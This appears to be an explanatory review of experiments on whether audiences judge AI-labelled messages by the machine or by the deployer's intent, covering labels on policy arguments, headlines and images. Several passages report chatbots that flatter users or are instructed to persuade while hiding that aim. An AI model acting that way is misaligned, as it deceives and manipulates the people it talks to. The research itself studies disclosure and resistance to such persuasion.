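# Do people judge AI messages by who made them or by what the deployer intends?

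## The question and what would answer it

People often rate a message, or its sender, lower when they learn that an AI system produced it, even if the human version has the same words. Researchers call this drop the AI penalty, and they disagree about its cause. It may be partly a reaction to the machine and partly a reaction to the person or organisation that chose to use it, perhaps to save money, to reach many people at once or to avoid putting a name to the words. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on the machine. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to let users know that they are dealing with an AI system (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

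Suppose a chatbot texts a pensioner: "The new flu vaccine is in stock near you. Shall I book you a slot this week?" Either a public health agency or the company that sells the vaccine could have set up the chatbot. The same "AI-generated" label would be accurate in both cases, but the pensioner would still have a reason to treat the texts differently, since only the company earns money on every dose.

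A deployer is the person or organisation that chooses to use an AI system to send or publish a message, here the agency and the company. Source type is whether the label or the experimenter attributes the message to a human, an AI or both. An AI label is a notice that someone made or altered content with AI. It is usually a process label, which covers only how the content was made, whereas a harm label warns that the content may mislead or is false. Inferred intent is whatever the audience concludes, unprompted, about the deployer's aim, honesty, care or gain, such as "somebody is selling something" when the pensioner reads "AI-generated". Stated intent is an aim that the experimenter or the label spells out, such as "The manufacturer sent this to increase sales".

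A deployer's intent has four parts, and experimenters rarely vary all of them. The deployer may aim to inform or to persuade. It may be honest or hide something, such as a known side effect. It may take care, for example by having a nurse check each text, or send whatever the AI produces. The fourth part is who gains, whether in money, votes or public health. Deployers can easily differ on one part and match on the others. The agency may want to persuade as much as the company does, because it has a vaccination target to meet, and differ only in who gains. If an experimenter says only that a message "aims to persuade", the audience has to guess how honest and careful the deployer is and who gains.

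### Why an audience might look for intent, or stop at the machine

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) makes the most general argument for attending to intent. It holds that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, called epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. On this account, a reliable informant must be competent enough to have genuine information and benevolent enough to want to share it. Benevolence can fail through malice or indifference to the truth, so it covers both a deployer's honesty and care. The paper treats other people's interests and honesty as a bigger problem than their competence, because others are mistaken no more often than we are but sometimes benefit from misleading us. For example, we can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she has one to sell, even though she knows just as much about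 them. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian doubted that vigilance matters so much. Sperber (2013) replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because of it.

People can judge competence and good faith separately when the informant is a chatbot, too. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants whose interface exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics rated its good intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 for participants who saw no such warning. This was the largest gap on any of the trust measures, and the participants who saw the warning did not necessarily think the chatbot was less competent.

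Consumer researchers had reached a similar idea by studying advertising. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed that people build up knowledge of persuaders' goals and tactics, which they use to cope with later persuasion attempts and to revise their opinion of the marketer. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe persuasion knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics plus assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish with them. On this model, an AI label should matter if it makes readers think someone is trying to influence them, but it may well not do so. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that naming the source does not by itself trigger that recognition, and that a disclosure changes responses when it gives people information about intent that they lacked.

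The main reason to expect people to react to the machine itself is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut proposed by the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar. When people learn that a machine is at work, they apply their general beliefs about machines without examining the particular one. *Machine heuristic* (2024) turned the idea into a seven-item questionnaire over three surveys with 1,129 people. It lists six sets of descriptions that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, stress the less flattering ones, such as impersonality and emotional coldness. They add that objectivity is welcome in technical work but conflicts with what people expect of political conversation. The same shortcut could therefore raise trust in an AI that checks accounts and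 lower trust in one that canvasses for votes.

Judgements of fairness make it hard to separate source from intent, because they are partly judgements about motive. Someone who trusts a machine because it draws no salary and has no career to protect is reacting to the source. They are also inferring an intent, but they attribute it to the machine rather than its deployer.

### Three claims that sound alike

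The statement that people judge AI messages by intent and not by source can mean at least three things, which need different evidence.

- The size claim: when an experimenter varies both source type and intent, intent has the larger effect.
- The pathway claim: an AI label lowers ratings only through the intent that it leads people to infer, so fixing the intent removes the AI penalty.
- The self-report claim: people say that they care more about intent.

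Researchers usually test the size claim with a 2×2 experiment, which crosses two factors with two levels each and randomly assigns each participant to one of the four combinations. Here are invented results for the vaccine text, as average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Stated aim: inform the public | Stated aim: sell the vaccine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wrote it | 5.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
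| AI wrote it | 5.4 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Average | 5.6 | 4.0 | |

A main effect is the difference between the two levels of one factor, averaged over the other factor. The main effect of source type is 5.0 minus 4.6, an AI penalty of 0.4. The main effect of intent is 5.6 minus 4.0, or 1.6. With these numbers the size claim is true and the pathway claim is false, because participants who know the aim still rate the AI 0.4 lower in both columns, which the 1.6 alone doesn't show.

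Even the size claim is hard to interpret, because source type and intent have no common unit and the experimenter decides how strong each contrast is. If the right-hand column had read "to sell a vaccine the company knows to be useless", the effect of intent would surely have been larger, with no change in how people feel about machines. The comparison has therefore been shown only for the wordings tested.

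Other results were possible:

| Pattern (invented) | Human, inform | AI, inform | Human, sell | AI, sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the aim removes the AI penalty | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Source type outweighs intent | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| The AI penalty depends on the aim | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The pathway claim predicts the top row, but testing it also requires a companion experiment in which nobody states an aim. Suppose readers in that experiment put the chance that the sender is selling at 30% for a human text and 80% for an AI text. Suppose also that trust is 5.6 when the sender isn't selling and 1.6 points lower when the sender is. Expected trust is 5.6 − 0.3 × 1.6 = 5.12 for the human text and 5.6 − 0.8 × 1.6 = 4.32 for the AI text. The AI penalty of 0.8 comes entirely from readers' guesses about selling. Inferred intent is therefore the mediator, the variable through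 which authorship affects trust. If everyone is told the aim, readers no longer need to guess, and the penalty disappears.

In the bottom row the AI penalty is 1.0 when the aim is to inform and 0.4 when it is to sell. The 0.6 difference is the interaction, which is how much the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Theory does not settle whether the AI penalty should be larger or smaller when the aim is to persuade. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who crossed a human or AI campaigner with an informing or persuading aim, give a reason for each. The AI penalty might be larger because a machine that tries to persuade seems especially manipulative, since it can be neither embarrassed nor held to account. Or it might be smaller because the persuasion penalty, the drop in ratings for outreach that aims to persuade, may already leave ratings so low that using AI lowers them little further.

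The self-report claim predicts none of these rows, because people could sincerely say that intent matters most to them and still produce the row in which source type outweighs it. Stated preferences and reactions do differ in this field. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research on news disclosures in which participants preferred detailed accounts of AI use, yet reported less trust and subscribed less when they got them.

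### Measuring the inference

A deployer's text message normally arrives with no stated aim, so a study needs to capture the inference people draw unaided. The easy method is to ask them. The experimenter shows the message with or without an AI label, collects ratings of trust and of a suspected mediator, and estimates how much of the label's effect on trust runs through the mediator. *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure on advertising value* (Bui, 2025) used this method with 358 people who saw an advertisement for an invented brand of trainers. Disclosing the use of AI lowered the advertisement's perceived value and people's intention to buy, and ratings of its credibility mediated both drops. Bui reasons from persuasion knowledge, but the questionnaire covered credibility and not motive, so participants may not have thought about the brand's motives at all.

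A deeper weakness of the method is that researchers randomize who sees the label but not who suspects the sender. To interpret the effect of suspicion, the mediator, as causal, they must assume that nothing else the label changes affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) describes this assumption as much less plausible than random assignment of the treatment. If the label simply irritates people, the irritation could lower both their trust and their opinion of the sender's motives, and suspicion would seem to have reduced trust when it hadn't. Participants who rate motives after trust may also be using the second answer to justify the first.

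Manipulating the mediator, here the perceived motive, gives stronger evidence than measuring it, because participants are then randomly assigned to the motive too. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) does both. In its scenarios, either a human executive or an AI named Evalu8 checks that a company keeps to its ethical rules, and people favour the AI. In a study of 299 people about a bank, the average evaluation was 5.24 for the AI version and 4.21 for the human one. Participants saw fewer ulterior motives in the AI (3.02 against 4.36), and in the mediation analysis that difference accounted for a significant part of the AI's advantage.

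Then the team recruited 601 people and told half of them that the checker, human or AI, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If the AI's advantage came from people seeing fewer ulterior motives in it, this shared bad record should have shrunk the advantage. But intention to buy was higher for the AI by 0.32 points without the record and by 0.30 points with it (interaction p = .957). This would count heavily against the claim that ulterior motives explain the advantage, except that participants told of the same record still saw more ulterior motive in the human, 5.34 to 4.84. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a deep-seated belief in human self-interest. That is plausible, but the result fits equally well with some other advantage of the AI that is unrelated to motive. Experimenters who state an intent therefore have to check that the audience infers it. The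 study also varied the motives of the checker, not those of the company that deployed it.

If the check succeeds and the AI penalty falls once the aim is plain, the size of the fall still doesn't measure how much of the penalty ran through inferred intent. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) explains why, and the bottom row of the invented patterns gives an example. There, readers of an unexplained text put the chance of a sales motive at 50% whether a human or an AI wrote it, so the label doesn't change what they infer. The AI penalty is 0.7, the average of 1.0 without a sales motive and 0.4 with one. Stating that the aim is to sell lowers it to 0.4. That fall of 0.3 comes entirely from the interaction between the label and the aim, not from mediation.

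A further experiment can help show how much of an effect comes from what people infer. A separate group sees the same profiles and only guesses the unstated trait, such as a candidate's party. This was tested with American candidates for mayor, where voters tend to assume that a Black candidate is a Democrat. Much of the effect of race on the vote came from that assumption, while the effect of political experience was mostly direct. A similar experiment on AI messages would show people the vaccine text, with and without its label, and ask only who they think sent it and for what purpose.

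### Ratings and behaviour

Most of these experiments ask participants for their opinions about a message or situation they read about on a screen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch concede that ratings of described outreach cannot confirm that people would avoid actual outreach. People's opinions of a source can also differ from their reactions to its message. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes earlier research in which people rated the AI as less trustworthy than a human but found arguments with an AI label as persuasive as those with a human one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar split among 2,610 people using a chatbot that flattered them. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations but did not reduce its influence on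 them. Disclosing only that the chatbot was an AI did not change even the ratings.

Vignette studies can exaggerate the effect of a label or understate readers' suspicion of the sender's motives. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch kept participants on the page describing the outreach for at least ten seconds, which is more attention than many text messages get, so their ratings may exaggerate what a label does on a phone. But participants in a vignette study also have no personal stake in the message. Sperber and colleagues discuss experiments in which distracted participants later remembered false statements about invented Hopi words as true, which some psychologists took as proof that people believe by default. A mistake about Hopi vocabulary had no consequences for the participants, and when other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic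 belief disappeared. Vigilance takes effort, and people make little of that effort when something doesn't concern them. A made-up company with a made-up vaccine may therefore draw less suspicion about its motives than a real company offering to vaccinate the reader.

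## Policy arguments labelled as written by AI

Researchers who study policy arguments can measure changes in people's views as well as their ratings of the sender. They ask people how much they support a policy, show them an argument about it, and ask again. If an AI label puts readers off, their views should move less when the argument has one.

### One text under three labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, ran this test on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four short arguments, and the team corrected the factual errors by hand. The positions were that geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) is too risky to consider, that importing medicines endangers safety controls and the domestic industry, that colleges should pay athletes a salary, and that social media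 platforms should be liable for harmful posts. The team picked topics on which it expected people's opinions to be weak, because researchers can't tell whether a label weakens a text that persuades nobody.

Each participant read one argument. Some were told that it came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", others that it came from "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy", and the rest received it as "information" (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, preprint). To make the labels believable, the team had everyone choose a number from one to ten, supposedly to decide whose view they would read. Their choice did not change the text.

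Support for the positions rose by 9.74 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages for each label were close together:

| Label | Change in support | Rated accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| No label | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

After the researchers adjusted for topic and each person's starting position, the AI-labelled text moved people 1.04 points less than the human-labelled text (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80) and 0.11 points more than the unlabelled text (−1.73 to 1.96). Neither difference is statistically significant, nor are the differences in judged accuracy and sharing. Other experiments have found that people believe news headlines less when they carry an AI label, but readers in this study rated the arguments about equally accurate regardless of the label.

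The difference was not statistically significant, but the AI label may still have weakened the argument. The interval includes losses of up to 2.89 points, or 27% of the 10.73-point effect under the human label. It therefore excludes a loss of a half or a third, but not a quarter. The team planned its sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference. With the study's standard error of 0.94, a true loss of 2 points, which could decide a close referendum, would have come out non-significant more than four times in ten.

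Gallegos and colleagues point out that the comparison between the AI label and no label should matter more to lawmakers, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. The interval for that comparison rules out a penalty of more than 1.73 points, which is less than a fifth of the unlabelled text's effect.

Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it. Without a label, 39% thought that a human had written the text, 31% thought that an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. When the team excluded people who doubted their label, the gap between the AI-label and human-label groups grew to 1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10), just short of significance. But this removed 57 people from the human-label group and only 29 from the AI-label group, so the two groups were no longer strictly comparable. The people left in the human-label group, who believed that a human expert had written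 GPT-4o's text, may have been easier to persuade.

The exception was age. Older participants moved 3.13 points less when the text was labelled as written by AI than when it was labelled as written by a human (−5.80 to −0.46). This result barely survived a correction for multiple comparisons (p = .044), and the experiment found no such difference by party, education, prior knowledge or experience with AI. It should be replicated before anyone relies on it, particularly as the average participant was 40. Still, it matters for messages to older people, such as texts about flu vaccine, because they were the only group in which this experiment found an AI penalty.

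In Stanford HAI's policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), the same team concludes that labels may make authorship more transparent but may not be enough by themselves. The data support this, but both labels included the word "expert", and arguments labelled only "AI-generated" might persuade less. The arguments were also accurate, which could have protected them from being discounted as AI-written. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), however, a misleading account of trickle-down economics influenced readers whether the researchers credited it to a human or to an AI.

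The experiment provides less evidence about intent. Every participant expected "information" from a collection that the researchers had put together. No company, campaign or agency appeared, so the only visible deployer was the research team, which was the same for everyone and probably seemed harmless. If an AI penalty arises because people suspect the deployer, participants had nobody to suspect, and the pathway claim predicts the null result as well as its rivals do. The null does count against a strong reaction to the machine itself, since labelling the arguments as AI-written reduced the change in views only slightly.

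### Openness to the other side

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) tested whether people are more willing to listen to an opposing view when it comes from an AI. In four preregistered experiments with about 2,100 participants in total, everyone read an argument against their own position, with the same text attributed to either an AI or a human.

Two of the experiments, with 457 and 449 people, used an argument about universal healthcare. One compared ChatGPT with another participant in the study, and the other compared it with an expert on the topic. These were the average ratings:

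| | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informativeness | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Persuasive intent | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

People saw ChatGPT as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them than either human, and all six differences were significant. In a third experiment, with 529 people, an argument about vaccination came from Bard, Google's chatbot later renamed Gemini, or from a social media influencer. Participants felt more receptive to the opposing view when it came from Bard, and were more willing to share it and look for more information. The last experiment, with 665 people, credited an argument about gun control to Google's PaLM 2 or to an advocacy group. Those who thought it came from the AI also felt warmer towards people on the other side, at 40.52 on a feeling thermometer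 compared with 36.03 for those who thought it came from the advocacy group.

This is the main evidence that an AI label can lower perceived persuasive intent. In Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025), Tormala says that "people believe AI has no persuasive intent". That is stronger than the ratings support, since ChatGPT's 5.17 for persuasive intent is only slightly below the fellow participant's 5.59.

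The choice of human comparison also matters a great deal. ChatGPT's rating for persuasive intent hardly changed between the two healthcare experiments, while the human's rose from 5.59 for a fellow participant to 6.54 for an expert. The AI's lead tripled because people suspected the expert more. Influencers and advocacy groups are even stronger cases. An advocacy group exists to persuade, so readers can infer its aim from its name, but they can't tell from "PaLM 2" who wanted the argument written. Source type and inferred intent therefore changed together. No participants read an argument from an advocacy group's own chatbot, which would have separated the two.

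Lu and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis on the vaccination experiment and found that bias, informativeness and persuasive intent all helped to explain why people were more receptive to Bard. These mediators were measured rather than manipulated, so they may not have caused the difference, and the analysis could not show how much of it was due to intent alone.

The team measured how receptive people felt, and found only preliminary evidence that their attitudes changed. Two other experiments, which used conversations instead of written texts, measured changes in belief directly and found no advantage for AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) recruited 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, and had GPT-4o try to talk them out of it. Some participants were told they were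 talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. The comparison is slightly weakened because 21% of the "expert" group suspected an AI and only 45% clearly described a human.

*Artificial Influence?* reports a similar experiment on 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. All of them talked to ChatGPT, but some believed they were talking to an expert or to another respondent who disagreed with them. Only the expert label increased persuasion, and the ChatGPT label was no more effective than the fellow respondent label. Participants' views of how objective and knowledgeable AI is did not change the effect of the ChatGPT label, which fits poorly with the idea that people yield to AI because it seems impartial. Natasha Goel, whose study this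 was, writes in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025) that there was little evidence that people were persuaded because the source was AI.

### Whether the label can help a persuader hide

Stanford also reports Lu's suggestion that social media companies trying in good faith to show users balanced information could credit it to AI, so that people read it less defensively. Tormala adds that the effect does not depend on the information being accurate, so misinformation could benefit as well. A company acting in bad faith would also get the same benefit, because an AI label does not show the company's motives.

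A company that sells flu vaccine could publish an argument for compulsory vaccination, accurately labelled "AI-generated" but without the company's name. If readers assume that an AI has no stake in the matter, the label makes the argument look disinterested and does not point them to the company. The experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues cannot show whether this happens, because neither named a deployer or an aim. It would require people to see AI text as disinterested and to be more easily persuaded as a result.

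More recent evidence on whether people see AI as disinterested points the other way. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 British and American participants with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Those outside the control group debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to an AI, and others that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. They expected the AI label to work better, partly because of work by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek. Instead, belief in the theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 with the human one. Participants rated the partner labelled as AI as less neutral and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide. In a mediation analysis, the difference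 in perceived neutrality accounted for 3.86 of the 5.88 points between the two labels.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots and that this matters more when the subject is their own health. Wariness may well have grown, since Bard and PaLM 2 date from 2023. The topic is a weaker explanation, because Lu and colleagues used healthcare and vaccination too. The human partners probably explain part of the reversal, a possibility Ballot and colleagues also raise, because a student or a trainee social worker has much less of an agenda than an influencer or an advocacy group. Two design choices may also have inflated the 6-point gap. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which may have left the more trusting ones in the human-label group. They also had the AI write in a blunter, more human style under both labels,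 which may have jarred with people who knew it was an AI. Still, the bias would have to be large for the true effect to favour AI.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides better evidence that seeming neutral helps a persuader, because it randomized whether ChatGPT was described as biased. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. A stronger warning added the possible political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group and by 0.86 points after the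 stronger warning, so the warning removed 28% of the persuasion (interval 16% to 40%).

A fourth group read only that AI models can have biases in no particular direction, which their makers try to correct. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this did. People therefore resisted ChatGPT because they thought it leaned against them, not only because it was imperfect, and the transcripts show them writing more and arguing harder. Of everything tested in these experiments, the stronger warning comes closest to revealing the people behind an AI, although it was about the company that built ChatGPT and not someone who had deployed it for a purpose. In the control group, most people had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, and the AI persuaded them well.

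Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole inference with a chatbot instructed to persuade people with facts without revealing that this was its goal. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with it about one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label together with the chatbot's aim and instructions. If the AI label helps a persuader hide its intent, people who saw only the label should have felt less manipulated, or been persuaded more, than people who saw no notice.

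Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and 13.1 points with the AI label. After adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08). Participants' feelings of being manipulated were also practically the same. Their awareness that someone had been trying to persuade them was 0.14 points lower with the label on a 7-point scale. This is the direction the worry predicts, but the difference was not significant (p = .11).

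The label may have done so little because it told people nothing new. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including the one with no notice, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. But adding an AI label also increased persuasion by only 0.11 points in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, where just 31% of those without a label thought that an AI had written the text. That experiment is closer to the case of an article or a leaflet, where readers often can't tell who wrote the text and a label might do more to disguise a persuader. Neither experiment's results are compatible with a gain of much more than 2 points. The claim that an AI label disguises a persuader therefore has little support, at least when the alternative is no label.

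The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that the label doesn't reveal the persuader's aim. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed people the aim and instructions, the shift in attitudes fell by about half, to 6.3 points, and awareness of the persuasion attempt rose by 0.71 points. All three groups had been told that the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy", but knowing this and knowing that it was an AI had not made them think hard about its purpose. Some of the effect may come from annoyance at learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal. The researchers disclosed everything together, so they can't separate the effects of each part. In their earlier experiment on campaign outreach, stating a persuasive aim also lowered people's evaluations.

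A warning can make people harder to persuade without naming a particular deployer. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to an AI instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), and trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly. Like an "AI-generated" label, this warning is about the machine, but it also raises the possibility that somebody gave the machine a goal.

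In the second experiment, Orchinik and Rand gave one group the general warning and another the same warning plus the direction in which the AI would argue. The specific warning reduced the change in views by 3.50 points and the general one by 3.23, which was not a significant difference. The experiment is too small to show that a general warning is enough, or that regulators needn't require anything about the particular chatbot. Both intervals run from roughly zero to 7 points, so it could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit from the extra detail. Neither warning named who had set up the chatbot.

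## Headlines and images labelled as AI-generated

AI labels make people believe headlines and news pictures less, though they barely changed how much policy arguments persuaded people. This may be because readers can weigh an argument's reasons for themselves, whoever wrote it, while a headline or picture gives them less to weigh. They can't tell from a post whether a company has really recalled a vaccine, for example, so they have to rely on whoever posted it.

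It is harder to establish what the label makes people suspect. Someone who sees "AI-generated" above a headline about a flu vaccine might think that the software got the facts wrong, that nobody checked them, or that somebody made up the story to sell vaccines. Any of these suspicions would lower an accuracy rating, but the first is about the software and the other two are about the deployer.

### What readers think the label means

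Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, in late summer 2023, 1,976 Americans each saw 16 headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Half were true and came from mainstream news outlets, and half were false and came from fact-checking websites. ChatGPT also wrote a version of each headline from the full article. Participants rated either the accuracy of each headline or their willingness to share it, on 6-point scales.

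Labelling an AI-written headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 0.17 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines. It was also similar for human journalists' headlines wrongly labelled as AI-generated, which lost between 0.12 and 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. Participants were reacting to the label and not to the writing, since without labels they rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals.

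A label reading "False" lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the "AI-generated" label did, so readers don't treat the two labels as equivalent. They reacted roughly as if the AI label meant a three-in-ten chance that the headline deserved a "False" label. The ratings alone don't show where that doubt came from, since readers could have suspected an unreliable machine or a dishonest publisher.

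The second experiment, with 3,003 people in the US and the UK in March 2024, looked for the source of the doubt by varying what participants believed about the label. Some of them first read a definition of "AI-generated":

- In the weak definition, a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style.
- In the medium definition, a journalist chose the topic and provided sources, and AI wrote a first draft.
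- In the strong definition, AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article.

The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points when participants had no definition of it and by 0.08 points when they had the strong definition. It had no significant effect when they had the weak or medium definition. Without guidance, then, people reacted as if the AI had worked alone. Altay and Gilardi also asked participants without a definition what the label meant. These participants agreed most that AI had written the whole article (5.11 on a 7-point scale) and least that it had chosen the topic (3.29).

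Altay and Gilardi thus manipulated the suspected mediator instead of only measuring it. But their definitions differed in more than the amount of automation. The weak and medium ones both mention a journalist, so readers also learn that a professional was involved and could have caught mistakes, which bears on the deployer's care. None of the definitions bears directly on the deployer's honesty or gain, since a journalist can write a misleading article by hand.

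The simplest reading is that people mainly worried that nobody had checked the text. However, some may have imagined a website that publishes automated stories to earn advertising money, and the mention of a journalist could have dispelled that suspicion too. Altay and Gilardi also describe research by Toff and Simon, who found that labelled news articles lost much less trust when readers could see a list of the sources the AI had used. This supports the simpler reading, because such a list makes an article easier to check but reveals little about why somebody published it.

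### Process labels and harm labels

A platform that wants people to doubt a fabricated picture could warn them that it is misleading (a harm label) instead of explaining how it was made (a process label). Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared these approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. They point out that process labels usually go on all AI-made media, most of it harmless, so these labels may be successful if they inform people without changing what they share. Harm labels should reduce both belief and sharing, because they go on the small part that is likely to mislead.

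Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. The posts included claims that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York and that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. Participants first stated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then answered unrelated questions, so that the label was no longer fresh in their minds, and finally rated how much they believed the claim.

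The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants and five conditions. The control group saw the post without a label, and each of the other groups saw one of these:

| Label | Explanation below the image |
|---|---|
| AI-Generated | The media was generated using artificial intelligence |
| Artificial | The content has been edited or digitally altered |
| Manipulated | The media was altered, manipulated or fabricated |
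| False | Independent fact-checkers have reviewed the media |

Wittenberg and colleagues report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. This makes results from different scales comparable. The label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.24). If answers follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to below 56% of it. "False" lowered belief by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The effect of "Manipulated" was significantly larger than that of "AI-Generated", but the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" was not significant.

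The label "AI-Generated" had almost no effect on what people said they would do. Willingness to share fell by 0.04 standard deviations, well within the range of chance, and willingness to like, comment or look for information changed just as little. The other three labels reduced willingness to share, like and look for information. Altay and Gilardi, who also found a clearer effect on belief than on sharing, suggest that most people are so unwilling to share news that a label can hardly lower their willingness further. That can't fully explain this result, because the other three labels did lower willingness to share the same posts.

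Another possible explanation is that people consider how sharing something will look to others. It is embarrassing to share something visibly labelled "manipulated", in a way that sharing an AI picture may not be. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) describes research by Epstein and colleagues which found that people take "Manipulated" and "Deepfake" to mean that content is intentionally misleading, and "AI Generated" to describe how it was made. If so, the wording of a label partly determines whether readers infer an intent to deceive.

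The labels in the first experiment differed in several ways at once, so the second experiment, run in December 2023 with 4,356 people, varied the parts of the label separately in a 3×2 design. The process part described the image as "edited or digitally altered" or as "generated using artificial intelligence", or was left out. The harm part warned that the image "could mislead people", or was left out. One of the six conditions therefore had no label.

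Averaged over the other factor, the AI statement lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations, the "altered" statement by 0.12 and the warning about misleading people by 0.14. A label with both the AI statement and the warning lowered belief by 0.34 compared with no label. The published averages and interactions imply that the AI statement alone lowered belief by about 0.23 and the warning alone by about 0.21, so their combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, about 0.44.

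The shortfall of 0.10 is the interaction, which is not significant for belief. For the credibility of the image, the interaction is larger (0.19) and significant. The shortfall may arise because people who already doubt a post have less belief left to lose, or because many readers had already concluded from "AI-generated" that the image could mislead them, so they learned little from the warning. Participants reported that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even the labels that only described how it was made.

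An AI label on a realistic image can make readers doubt a claim without making them suspect anyone. A photograph of an arrest is evidence that the arrest happened, but a generated picture is not, so the label removes a reason to believe the claim whatever the sender's motive. A label on a headline removes no evidence, so the drop in belief must come from readers' guesses about the text or its publisher.

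Wittenberg and colleagues did not ask what participants thought of the person who posted the image. They note that labels might change opinions of that person, depending on what intentions audiences infer. Both experiments showed one post at a time with a small banner below the image, and some participants still failed to notice the label at first. The effect may disappear on a busier page. In a mock Facebook feed shown to Canadians for The Dais' *Human or AI*, small labels made no meaningful difference to trust or sharing, and labels that filled the screen had the largest effect.

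### What labels do to true posts

Every post in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. In practice, AI labels also appear on accurate posts. A newspaper might illustrate an accurate report about the flu season with a generated picture of a clinic, and the label on the picture could make readers doubt the report.

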